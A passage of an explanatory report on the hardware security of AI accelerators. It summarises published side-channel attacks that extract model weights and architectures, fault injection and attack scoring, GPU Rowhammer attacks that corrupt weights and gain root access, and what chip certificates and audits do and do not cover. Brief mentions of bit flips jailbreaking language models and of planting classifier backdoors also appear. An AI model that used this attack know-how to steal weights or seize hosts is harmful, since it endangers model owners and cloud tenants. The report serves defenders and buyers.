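The attack has since become more efficient. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered weights from the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that modern GPUs use for most matrix multiplication. BarraCUDA attacked only the GPU's general-purpose circuits. A GPU runs calculations in groups of 32 parallel threads. BarraCUDA predicted the signal from one thread and treated the others as noise, while Kraken predicted the signal from the whole group. Kraken also combined evidence from separate calculations that use the same weight, so it needed fewer traces.

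The network in that test had only two layers, but an attacker doesn't always need to steal a whole model. Horvath and colleagues point out that many companies change only a small part of a public model, so an attacker who has the public version needs only the changed weights. They also studied a language model running on an RTX 4090, a large consumer GPU, and found that the GPU's emissions still carried some information about the model from 100 cm away, through glass. They call this part of the work exploratory, and it falls far short of stealing a working language model at that distance.

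Recovering an architecture is much easier than recovering weights. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovers architectures from Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices. The attacker removes the chip's cooling and needs both physical access and the ability to run other models on the chip. For each layer, the attack tries up to 5,530 possible configurations on the chip and picks the one whose emissions best match those recorded from the target model. This takes about three hours per layer, or a little over nine days for a network with 75 layers.

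The attack doesn't recover any weights, but across 18 real models it got an average of 99.91% of the layer settings right. A typical mistake was to report a layer of 965 nodes as having 963. The average slightly overstates the attack's accuracy because 17 of the models have branches that rejoin later, and Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess correctly which layers the branches connect.

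An attacker may not have to touch the machine. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used an antenna to recover the architectures of models running on five high-end consumer GPUs from up to 6 metres away, including through walls. A GPU constantly emits radio signals whose strength changes as a model reads and writes memory. Each type of layer uses memory differently, so a separate neural network can learn to identify the layers from the signal. It correctly identified 97.6% of the layer sequence and 94.0% of the settings. Xiao and colleagues didn't try to recover weights, but an attacker who knows the architecture can build a closer substitute model and use it to craft more effective adversarial examples.

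Emissions can also expose users' data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recover the inputs to a model on the Edge TPU rather than the model itself. This is worrying for devices that process faces or medical images.

All of these targets are small devices or consumer cards. Horvath and colleagues expect the weight attack to work on a data centre GPU too, but to cost more, because the chip has many more processing units and the attacker might need a probe for each. A manufacturer could shield the chip, add noise or shuffle the order of the multiplications, though some of these defences would slow the model down. When the team reported BarraCUDA to NVIDIA, the company acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. That advice is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but it is little help to a company that sells drones, because its customers have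 physical access to the chips.

### Fault injection testing

In fault injection, the tester disturbs the chip rather than only measuring it. A brief drop in voltage or a badly timed clock signal can make a processor skip an instruction or get the wrong result from a yes-or-no check. If the check is meant to verify the firmware's signature, the chip may start malicious firmware.

According to ENISA, testers usually search for such a fault by looking for any disturbance that has a visible effect, then refining its strength, timing and location. Most effects are useless to an attacker. For instance, garbling the data that a chip sends out is fairly easy, but it doesn't change any decision the chip makes. Some faults during encryption are much more useful, because an attacker who compares correct and faulty results can sometimes calculate the key.

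The Chinese standard limits its test to startup. The tester tries to get past secure boot by changing the voltage, frequency, temperature or similar, with a timing signal from the manufacturer. The tester must make at least 10,000 attempts under the best conditions found, and the chip passes if no attempt succeeds. The standard only recommends secure boot, so some conforming chips will have no secure boot to test.

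Ten thousand attempts sounds like a lot. But suppose that an attack works once in 10,000 tries on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the tester sees no success at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

The test would therefore miss this attack about 37% of the time. By the 3/n rule, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. An attacker who could make one attempt every ten seconds would succeed after about 28 hours on average, which is practical for someone who has stolen a chip and has a place to work on it.

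The calculation also assumes that the tester found the best conditions. If a slightly different voltage or a moment a few nanoseconds later would have worked much better, 10,000 failures at the wrong setting prove very little. Smartcard laboratories also use lasers and electromagnetic pulses, which can target a small part of the chip. To speed up the search, manufacturers sometimes give them what ENISA calls open samples, versions of the product on which testers can run their own code and switch off some protections. This lets testers look for weak spots without wearing out or disabling one chip after another. They then have to repeat the attack on the real product.

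### Scoring an attack

After a laboratory breaks a chip, it has to judge how hard the attack would be for someone else. Laboratories that work under Common Criteria, an international framework for security evaluation, use a points scale. The scale for smartcards and similar devices covers time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the design, and access to chips, with extra points if the attack needs open samples. Each factor gets one score for identification, which means finding the attack and showing that it works, and another for exploitation, which means repeating it on another chip with written instructions.

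Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which an attacker extracts an encryption key from a secure chip by statistical analysis of traces:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 chips: 0 | Fewer than 10 chips: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
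| Total | 17 | 9 |

"Critical" knowledge is design information that the manufacturer keeps in a protected environment and shows only to staff who need it. "Specialised" equipment typically costs between €10,000 and €200,000. The points are the same in ENISA's 2025 guide, so the attack still scores 26.

A higher score means a harder attack, which is better for the manufacturer. Scores of 16 to 20 count as basic resistance, 21 to 24 as enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 as moderate, and 31 or more as high. If this is the easiest attack the laboratory can find, the chip has moderate resistance, five points short of high.

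That rating depends on the manufacturer keeping its design secret. If the critical information became public, the attack's score would fall by six points and the same chip's rating would drop to basic.

The rating also depends on what the attacker steals. ENISA gives no exploitation points if the secret is a master key that all the chips share, since nobody has to repeat the attack. In Thiebeauld's example, this would leave 17 points, which is also basic. A model's weights are like a master key in this respect, because the same weights may run on thousands of accelerators and a thief has to extract them only once.

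Some experts doubt that the smartcard scale suits other chips. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, argues that laboratories use it in places its designers never intended because there are few accepted alternatives. O'Donoghue chairs the group on attacks at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips. He points out that smartcards often share keys and are hard to update, whereas a connected chip usually has its own key and gets regular patches. Remote attacks matter more for connected chips, but the scale awards points for the number of samples an attacker uses up, which is mainly relevant to physical attacks. These objections are good for an accelerator's keys but less convincing for the weights, which are shared in much the same way as an old smartcard key.

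An AI chip's size also makes it difficult to test. ENISA expects testing a new smartcard chip at the highest level to take about three person-months, and an AI accelerator is far more complicated. Testing only a small part of a chip at that level is more realistic. For example, TÜV Rheinland (2022) certified a set of encryption circuits from the chip company Rambus after the laboratory SGS Brightsight had tested them at that level.

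A model's size can also distort the rating. Under ENISA's rules, an attack that would take too long to be useful counts as "not practical", which automatically gives the chip a high rating. A laboratory could reasonably apply this rule to the 8-billion-weight model above, even if it had recovered every weight it tried to extract, because the model would be obsolete before anyone finished extracting it. A customer who ran a small classifier on the same chip, or a public model with a few changed weights, would have much less protection than the rating suggests.

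## Can memory faults in a GPU change what a model does?

Laboratory fault injection requires physical access to the chip, but a program can sometimes cause faults in a GPU's memory by reading some parts of it so often that bits change in the parts next to them. This weakness, called Rowhammer, has affected ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show it on a separate graphics card, where it ruined image classifiers. Later attacks have used Rowhammer on GPUs to take over the whole computer.

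### How memory cells lose their charge

A GPU's main memory stores each bit as electrical charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to restore, or "refresh", it regularly. GDDR6, the type of memory on the GPUs that researchers have attacked so far, refreshes every row of cells at least once every 32 milliseconds.

To read a single bit, the memory has to open the entire row containing it. Each opening makes charge leak slightly faster from the neighbouring rows. This normally does no harm because the next refresh restores the charge in time. But if a program opens the same row thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that the weakest cells on four GPU models flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 openings. A GPU can open rows about 500,000 times per refresh period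 in each bank, a block of memory that opens one row at a time. The program never writes to the row it damages, so write permissions don't stop it.

As a built-in defence, memory chips detect rows that a program opens unusually often and give the neighbouring rows an extra refresh. However, they can track only a few rows at once, so attackers open many other rows as decoys.

Error-correcting code (ECC), the second defence, stores extra bits that let the memory repair or detect a small number of flips. On the workstation GPUs in these studies, ECC can repair one flipped bit in a block of 16 bytes and is meant to detect two. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%, so it is off by default on GPUs with GDDR6. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud companies that rented out such GPUs with ECC off.

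### One flipped bit in one weight

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent E and ten for the fraction F. For ordinary values, the weight is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, the sign and fraction are 0 and the exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Other flips do much less damage:

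| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

If a thousand inputs lie between −1 and 1 and every weight is 0.5, their weighted sum can't exceed 500. If one of those weights becomes 32,768, it can outweigh all the others combined, and the next layer then receives a meaningless number.

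Most weights are smaller than 1, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and an attacker who wants to change it must flip it from 0 to 1. Flips in that direction are the more common kind. On one GPU that Hu, Brown and colleagues tested in *GDDRHammer*, 347 of 379 flips went from 0 to 1.

The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so one flip can change a weight by at most about half of the format's range.

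### GPUHammer

GPUHammer tested an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. With error correction (ECC) off, it attacked four memory banks and found eight bit flips, at least one in each bank.

The attacker in this study shares the GPU with the victim, and the two take turns running programs on it. The attacker first looks for weak cells in their own memory, then frees that memory so that the victim's model is placed there. The team tested the attack on five image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3). Flipping the highest exponent bit of one weight reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%.

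Eight flips give an attacker few options, since only one bit in 16 has this effect. But the four banks were only about 1% of the card's memory, so a patient attacker could search the rest for more flips.

An operator would probably notice that a classifier had stopped working and reload it, so this attack mainly threatens availability. Flipping carefully chosen bits can do subtler harm. Lin, Yan and colleagues mention earlier work in which flipped bits jailbroke language models.

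### From a damaged model to the host computer

Three attacks published in 2026 flip bits in page tables instead of weights. A page table maps each of a program's addresses to a location in physical memory, and the GPU uses these tables to keep programs out of each other's data. NVIDIA GPUs store the tables in their own memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits. The attacker places an entry from one of their own page tables on a weak cell. If the right bit flips, the entry points to another page table, which the attacker can then edit to access all of the GPU's memory.

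The attacker can often reach the host's memory too, because a page table entry can point there. Many computers have a component, the IOMMU, that limits which parts of the host's memory a device may use. GDDRHammer works only if the IOMMU is off. So does *GeForge*, a similar attack, which Wan demonstrated on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, and a workstation card. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, which control how a computer starts. Once Hu, Brown and colleagues had found a suitable flip, their attack took an average of 63 seconds to gain access to all of the host's memory.

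GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the host's memory, including data that NVIDIA's driver shares with the GPU and trusts. The attack corrupts this data to make the driver, which has the operating system's privileges, write to memory it shouldn't. The attacker gets a root shell, which gives full control of the computer. A program with ordinary user rights can do this even if nobody else is using the GPU.

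All three attacks assume that ECC is off.

After gaining access to the GPU's memory in GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights. They also changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to 0%. This change left the weights intact, so checking them against a hash would not have detected it.

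An attacker with this access can also rewrite any weight, and no longer needs a weak memory cell where that weight is stored. This would be enough to plant a backdoor like the one Warnecke and colleagues put in a traffic sign classifier, but without a hardware trojan.

### How error correction can give the wrong answer

A very small code shows the problem. Suppose that the memory stores four copies of each bit, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. The decoder assumes that as few bits as possible have flipped:

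| Flips in a stored 0 | What the memory contains | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Repairs it to 0000 and correctly returns 0 |
| Two | 0011 | Can't tell which value is right, so reports an error |
| Three | 0111 | "Repairs" it to 1111 and wrongly returns 1 |

With three bit flips, the decoder makes the data worse and reports a successful repair. The result is silent data corruption, meaning wrong data that no part of the system flags.

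Real codes use far fewer extra bits but have the same weakness. In the GPUThor tests, when three bits flipped, an A6000's error correction flipped a fourth and recorded the error as corrected.

NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues infer that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data. If so, the protection is slightly weaker than advertised, because eight check bits can correct every single-bit error and detect every double-bit error in at most 120 bits of data, and 16 bytes contain 128. Some double-bit errors must therefore also go unnoticed.

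### GPUThor

Earlier attacks on GPUs opened the decoy rows about as often as the rows that did the damage, which wasted most of their effort. GPUThor opens the damaging rows much more often, up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. Lin and colleagues tested it on four workstation GPUs from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, attacking four banks on each for 24 hours per bank with ECC off:

| GPU | Flips found | Flips per GB | Double-bit errors | Triple-bit errors |
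|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,000 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,000 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,000 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,000 | 53 | 0 |

The last two columns count 16-byte blocks with two or three flips. In all, there were 387 double-bit and two triple-bit errors.

Most of these double errors seem to result from the sheer number of flips. If n flips land at random among m blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly n²/(2m). The four banks of the A5000 contain about 16.8 million blocks, so the formula predicts about 266 double errors, close to the 306 the team found. Because n is squared, an attack that causes 100 times as many flips causes about 10,000 times as many double errors. ECC stopped the earlier attacks because they caused too few flips to make double errors likely. When the team ran GPUHammer on the same A6000,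 it caused only 22 flips, and the expected number of double errors from 22 flips is less than one in 100,000.

Lin and colleagues then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the cloud company that owned the other three GPUs didn't offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack took over all four GPUs with ECC on, but Lin and colleagues demonstrated this only on the A6000.

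On that card, the attack caused one silent corruption and 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct. An uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, and the attack caused about one an hour. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, a figure the team got from a study of cloud GPUs, the machine would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

The errors also let the team take over the host in two ways. The silent corruption was more useful to an attacker because the GPU kept running normally. The team could then follow the GPUBreach method to get a root shell, even with the IOMMU on.

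The other way exploits the delay of about 10 milliseconds in which programs can keep using corrupted data after the GPU detects an uncorrectable error. The takeover needs less than one millisecond, but the team achieved it only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in suitable places.

ECC still makes the attack much slower. With ECC off, GPUThor took over the host of an A6000 in 1.1 minutes, including the search for a usable flip. With ECC on, the search took about four days and the rest of the attack just under two minutes. A search that long would be a serious obstacle for someone who rents a GPU for an hour, but would hardly hinder an employee with an account on a shared workstation.

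The evidence for the silent route is one error on one card, so it is hard to say how common such errors are. But an attacker needs only one such error, and the team searched only about 1% of that card's memory.

| Attack | GPUs on which it flipped bits | ECC | IOMMU | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Not relevant | Ruined models |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Access to all host memory |
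| GeForge | RTX 3060 and a workstation card | Off | Off | Root shell |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Root shell |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | On (A6000 only) | On for silent errors, off for detected ones | Root shell |

### Which GPUs are vulnerable?

The RTX A6000 is clearly vulnerable to bit flips. Hu, Brown and colleagues found them on 16 of the 17 cards they tested. The number ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte, so a test of one card is weak evidence of how vulnerable another card of the same model is.

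The same team found no flips on eight cards from the next generation, the RTX 6000 Ada. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, almost a third of such cards could still be vulnerable to the attack. GPUThor, a much stronger attack, also caused no flips on Ada workstation cards, or on the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and a laptop version of the RTX 3080. But these tests were shorter and covered only 1 GB of memory on each GPU. Lin and colleagues suggest that these cards either have different built-in defences, which a more sophisticated attack might get past, or aren't vulnerable at all.

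Most large AI models run on data centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside the processor. Nobody in these studies flipped a bit in HBM. GPUHammer failed on an A100, and GPUThor failed on an A30, a smaller data centre GPU. *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards* (Hellstrom, 2025) notes that the newer Hopper and Blackwell cards have error correction built into the memory chips and turned on by default. This hides single flips, so an attacker would have trouble even finding the weak cells.

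There are still reasons to worry about HBM. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite laboratory tests in which the older HBM2 chips flipped bits after about 20,000 openings, not many more than GDDR6 needs. Researchers have also defeated built-in error correction in DDR5, the memory used in ordinary computers. The A100 and its successors can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it. This would limit crashes, but it wouldn't help against a triple flip that the GPU's error correction treats as a single one. Owners of H100s can reasonably conclude that no published attack works on their GPUs, but an attack may still be possible.

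The attacker must also be able to run their own code on the GPU. Another tenant on the same GPU can do this, as can anyone who gets the owner to run a malicious program, but someone who can only send text to a hosted model normally can't.

### NVIDIA's advice

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). It gave the GDDRHammer team the same advice. The advice was correct for every attack on NVIDIA GPUs that researchers had published by then.

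NVIDIA issued new advice in August 2026, shortly before the GPUThor paper came out. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer considers it enough. It also advises customers to turn on the IOMMU and check that it works, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. It recommends data centre products for customers who need more assurance. Updating the driver doesn't fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware.

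NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the host. "Limit" is the safer word, since GPUThor's silent route worked with the IOMMU on. The advice is still good, because 26 of the 27 usable errors that Lin and colleagues found on the A6000 led to a takeover only with the IOMMU off. But the IOMMU protects the host's memory, not a model in the GPU's own memory, so another tenant could still read or change the model.

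Monitoring has gaps too. The GPU's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising. The GPU replaces a faulty row with a spare only after an uncorrectable error, so a silent error doesn't trigger a replacement. Still, a jump in the count of corrected errors would give an administrator good reason to suspect an attack.

A lasting fix needs new hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error-correcting codes, and memory that counts how often each row is opened and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Until then, the most reliable protection for a vulnerable card is probably to keep untrusted code off it.

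### Faults without an attacker

Bits also flip by accident, for example when a particle of radiation hits a cell or a component wears out. Chips can make arithmetic mistakes too, and ECC on the memory can't catch those because the memory stores the wrong result without changing it.

Such faults can be extremely rare on each chip but still routine for a large company. If each GPU silently corrupted a calculation once every 100 years on average, a company with 100,000 GPUs would have almost three corruptions a day. During training, GPUs regularly combine their results, so one wrong number can spread to every copy of the model.

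Accidents and attacks tend to flip different bits. A random flip in a 16-bit weight has a one in 16 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit, and most of the other flips change the weight by half or less. ECC also works much better against accidents. If 1,000 random flips built up across a 48 GB card, the chance that any two would be in the same 16-byte block is only about one in 6,000. Real accidents are less evenly spread, since one failing part can damage several neighbouring bits, but they don't involve a search for the weakest cells, as an attack does.

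Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could get a new card from NVIDIA for free by deliberately causing memory faults that the designers expected to be rare. Each memory bank on these GPUs has eight spare rows. After a ninth uncorrectable error in the same bank, the GPU reports that it has run out of spares, and the owner can ask for a replacement. GPUThor reached that point on a working A6000 within 18 hours.

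Operators can catch some silent errors, accidental or deliberate, by running the same calculation on two GPUs and comparing the results. This would also expose a tampered arithmetic library, unless the attacker had changed both copies. Each check doubles the computation required, so the method is practical for spot checks but not for every answer from a busy service.

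## What do security certificates and reviews of AI chips cover?

Most buyers of AI chips rely on security tests that someone else has done, reported in a certificate or a review. A certificate confirms that a product met a fixed list of requirements, while a review records what experts found when they examined it. Buyers have to work out for themselves what the testers left out, because neither document covers it.

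### How to read a certificate

The details to look for are the exact product and version, the scope and depth of the laboratory's testing, the requirements and the expiry date.

A buyer can't always tell from a product's name which security level a certificate covers. For example, NIST lists two 2026 certificates for Motorola Solutions' Advanced Crypto Engine HSM, a device that stores cryptographic keys. One is for level 2 and the other is for level 3.

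The boundary causes even more confusion, because the certified part may be a small piece of what the customer buys. NIST gave Supermicro, which sells AI servers, certificate 5510 in September 2026, but it covers an encryption software library rather than a server. Thales TCT, which sells encryption equipment, lists a level 3 certificate for a card inside one model of its KeySecure product and a level 1 certificate for a software library in the same product line. A salesperson could truthfully advertise "level 3" for a machine that does some of its encryption at level 1.

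A module's overall level under FIPS 140-3 is the lowest level it reached in any area, so the module may have reached a higher level in others. For example, Apple puts "SL2/PHY3" in the names of some of its modules, which are level 2 overall but level 3 for physical security.

Certificates expire, usually after five years. NIST's *Certificate #4955*, for another company's firmware, is active, with a "sunset date" of 27 January 2030. NIST keeps separate lists of historical and revoked certificates, so a buyer should check the current status rather than rely on a copy from the vendor. An active certificate does not guarantee that the product will resist new attacks invented before the sunset date.

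### FIPS 140-3 and the H100

FIPS 140-3 covers a cryptographic module's encryption and keys, as well as how it authenticates its operators, resists tampering and tests itself. According to Ezurio's *FIPS Cryptographic Modules*, it is based on two international standards, one from 2012 for the requirements and one from 2017 for the test methods. Among other tests, the laboratory compares the module's encrypted output with known correct results and checks that the module erases its keys when it should.

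Level 1 requires correct cryptography but little physical protection. Level 2 also requires tampering to leave signs, such as a broken seal on an opened case, and operators to log in at least by role. Level 3 adds stronger barriers around the keys, and level 4 adds protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures. Testing includes laboratory measurements of side channels only at levels 3 and 4. The H100's level 2 certificate is therefore no evidence that it would withstand the emissions attacks or voltage disturbances described earlier.

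NIST issued that certificate on 28 July 2026 for a hardware module called "H100 Tensor Core GPU". The vendor defines the boundary in the module's security policy, which also lists the keys and functions inside it. The module's name suggests that the boundary encloses the whole GPU, but only the security policy can confirm this. Some names indicate a narrower boundary, as in Micron's certificate for a "Controller Sub Chip Security Subsystem".

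The cryptographic module in NVIDIA's Vera processor was still under review in early November 2026. NIST certified it on 23 November as the "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module". PSC stands for "Platform Security Controller", which NVIDIA describes as an embedded security engine. The certificate therefore covers one component of the processor, not the cores that run customers' programs.

Even if the H100's boundary includes the whole GPU, the requirements concern only part of its security. They cover whether the encryption is correct, who may use the keys, and whether the module checks its own firmware. They don't cover whether another tenant can read weights from the GPU's memory, whether memory faults can change those weights, or whether the driver on the host has flaws. A FIPS laboratory treats keys, passwords and similar secrets as sensitive, but model weights as ordinary customer data that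 the module may encrypt on their way in.

A certificate like the H100's is still rare. No other GPU appears by name in the certificates NIST issued between mid-January and late November 2026. AMD's certificates from that period cover a security coprocessor in personal computer chips with code names such as "Strix Halo" and "Granite Ridge", not its Instinct data centre GPUs. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) named 173 modules on 26 November, none of them from NVIDIA or AMD, and left eight unnamed. NVIDIA will probably not receive a certificate for any of its newer GPUs soon, unless one is among the eight unnamed modules.

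### Common Criteria

FIPS 140-3 applies one set of requirements to every cryptographic module, but Common Criteria, the international framework behind the smartcard ratings in an earlier section, lets the vendor choose which security claims to make. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist and its claimed security functions. A laboratory tests those claims, and a national authority issues the certificate.

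An industry group or government can write a protection profile, a ready-made set of claims for one type of product, to make products comparable. A published profile covers dedicated security components, the small parts of a device that store keys and identities. It might apply to an accelerator's root of trust, but it wouldn't cover weights in the accelerator's main memory. There doesn't seem to be a profile for AI accelerators themselves. The closest equivalent is the Chinese association standard for data centre accelerators, T/CSAC 024—2025, which is not part of Common Criteria.

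The depth of the evaluation is rated separately from the claims, from evaluation assurance level (EAL) 1 to EAL7. At higher levels, the laboratory sees more of the design, tests more of it and looks harder for weaknesses, but the claims can stay the same. For example, one chip might be evaluated at EAL6 on a single claim, that its debug port can't reveal a key, and another at EAL2 on 20 claims, including isolation between tenants. A cloud company that rents chips to strangers would learn more from the second evaluation, despite its lower level, because it covers isolation between tenants.

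sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (2026) records a Dutch EAL4+ certificate for part of DRIVE OS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles. The certificate followed an evaluation by SGS Brightsight and is valid from 19 February 2026 to 19 February 2031. It covers the software that keeps virtual machines apart on a car's computer, but not the chip underneath.

At EAL4, the evaluators get the source code as well as the design documents. They repeat a sample of the vendor's tests, add some of their own, and try to break the product's security. In this evaluation, they tested it against an attacker with "enhanced-basic" potential, which ranks below moderate and high. The plus sign means that NVIDIA also has a basic procedure for tracking and fixing flaws, but not that the laboratory has checked the fixes.

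In its security target, NVIDIA claims that the software controls which resources each virtual machine can reach, raises an alarm when something goes wrong and fails safely. The target follows no protection profile, according to sec-certs, which extracts such details automatically. The target excludes what happens when an attacker gets a virtual machine to run malicious instructions inside itself. If someone took over the virtual machine that runs a driving model, the certified software should stop them from reaching other virtual machines, but the certificate offers no assurance about the driving model.

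In the EU, the EUCC scheme has applied since February 2025 and is replacing the national schemes, using the same evaluation methods. Its certificates have two levels, "substantial" and "high", depending mainly on how thoroughly the laboratory looked for vulnerabilities. The search in the DRIVE OS evaluation was deep enough for "high", but that level indicates little about the range of claims evaluated. EUCC also requires certificate holders to watch for new vulnerabilities after certification and assess their impact.

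### Reviews without a pass mark

Cloud companies wanted security reviews that could keep up with firmware updates, so in 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data centres, started S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe how it works in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*. They work for NCC Group, which sells S.A.F.E. reviews.

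The vendor hires an approved review company and gives it design documents, circuit diagrams, source code and access to engineers. The reviewers start with a threat model, writing one themselves if the vendor has none. They then work through up to three scopes, each of which builds on the one before:

| Scope | What the reviewers look for | Example from NCC Group's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws that could compromise a single component | Mistakes in how firmware handles commands or combines cryptographic functions |
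| 2 | Flaws in how components interact | An unclear boundary between a main system and its new TEE, which let one attack the other |
| 3 | Weak protection against physical attacks | Faults injected into a device's main chip to get past its firmware checks |

In the scope 3 example, the reviewers quickly showed that the attack was plausible but did not say they had completed it. A product can have a S.A.F.E. review even if nobody has tried to disturb its voltage, so a buyer should check which scopes the review included.

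The reviewers send the vendor a detailed private report, and the vendor fixes what it can. After a retest, the vendor may ask for a short signed report for the public. The review has no pass or fail result. A vendor that wants to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement for a product and firmware version must publish the short report in the project's online repository, even if it lists unresolved problems. Reviewers can refuse to issue the short report if the vendor withheld too much information.

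The vendor can also decide not to publish anything, for example because the result is embarrassing, so the published reports are likely to make products look better than an average review would. If the repository has no report for an AMD accelerator, for instance, a buyer can't infer that nobody reviewed it or that a review went badly. It makes sense to ask the vendor for the detailed report under a confidentiality agreement.

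For each new firmware release, the vendor can give the reviewers a list of changes and the new source code. The reviewers then update the threat model and concentrate on what is new. This should be much quicker than starting again, though a small change can break an assumption in unchanged code.

### Minimum requirements

When a security review has no pass mark, each buyer has to decide what is good enough. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project addressed this with S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a set of minimum requirements that reviewers can use alongside S.A.F.E. According to *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article promoting Keysight's review service, all devices share a baseline that covers areas such as firmware, cryptography and PCIe. Accelerators have additional requirements for memory and the root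 of trust.

Some of these requirements are strict. Firmware needs signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge, and the device must refuse to return to an older version. The root of trust must be protected against side-channel and fault-injection attacks, whereas the Chinese standard makes testing for these optional. A scope 3 review can check whether the protections work on real hardware.

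The memory requirement is harder to interpret. System memory must support hardware encryption, but it is unclear whether this includes the memory inside an accelerator. The article's examples are Intel and AMD technologies for the memory of ordinary processors. If accelerator memory is included, NVIDIA's current GPUs would not meet the requirement, because they leave the weights unencrypted there. A vendor could still get a report, because when a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway and why. This flexibility is sensible for unusual designs, but it makes the minimum less strict, so buyers should read the justifications.

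### What an audit of Caliptra found

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, is the preferred implementation in S.O.L.I.D. NCC Group audited it for Microsoft in August and September 2023, following the S.A.F.E. requirements. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) contains far more detail than a short report, so it gives a good idea of what such a review involves.

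Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the review, with two more providing oversight. They examined the source code of the ROM (the permanent code that runs first), the small program that the ROM starts, and the main firmware. They did not attack a finished chip. The hardware design was officially out of scope, although they consulted it and briefly checked its signature circuits.

| Severity | Findings | Marked as fixed |
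|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | 0 |
| High | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 |
| Low | 6 | 6 |
| Informational | 13 | 12 |

One of the two high-severity flaws undermined the check on new firmware. Caliptra shared a circuit for calculating hashes with the rest of the chip. It was supposed to lock the circuit before using it, but the code didn't check that it held the lock. By interfering at the right moment, a malicious component elsewhere on the chip could make Caliptra verify a clean copy of the firmware and then run a malicious one. The other flaw could make Caliptra sign a report with a different key from the one in the certificate it supplied.

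Both findings were in code that anyone could read. Seven of the 26 findings, including the firmware flaw, were in the ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. For a product like this, 30 days of work before manufacture can save a vendor from replacing every chip.

NCC Group retested the fixes in October 2023. According to the summary, the team had correctly fixed everything, but the detailed table marks one informational finding as "Risk Accepted", meaning that the team chose not to fix it. NCC Group also found a new medium-severity problem, a weak defence against fault injection. It found this during a week meant for checking fixes, which suggests that the first review was incomplete.

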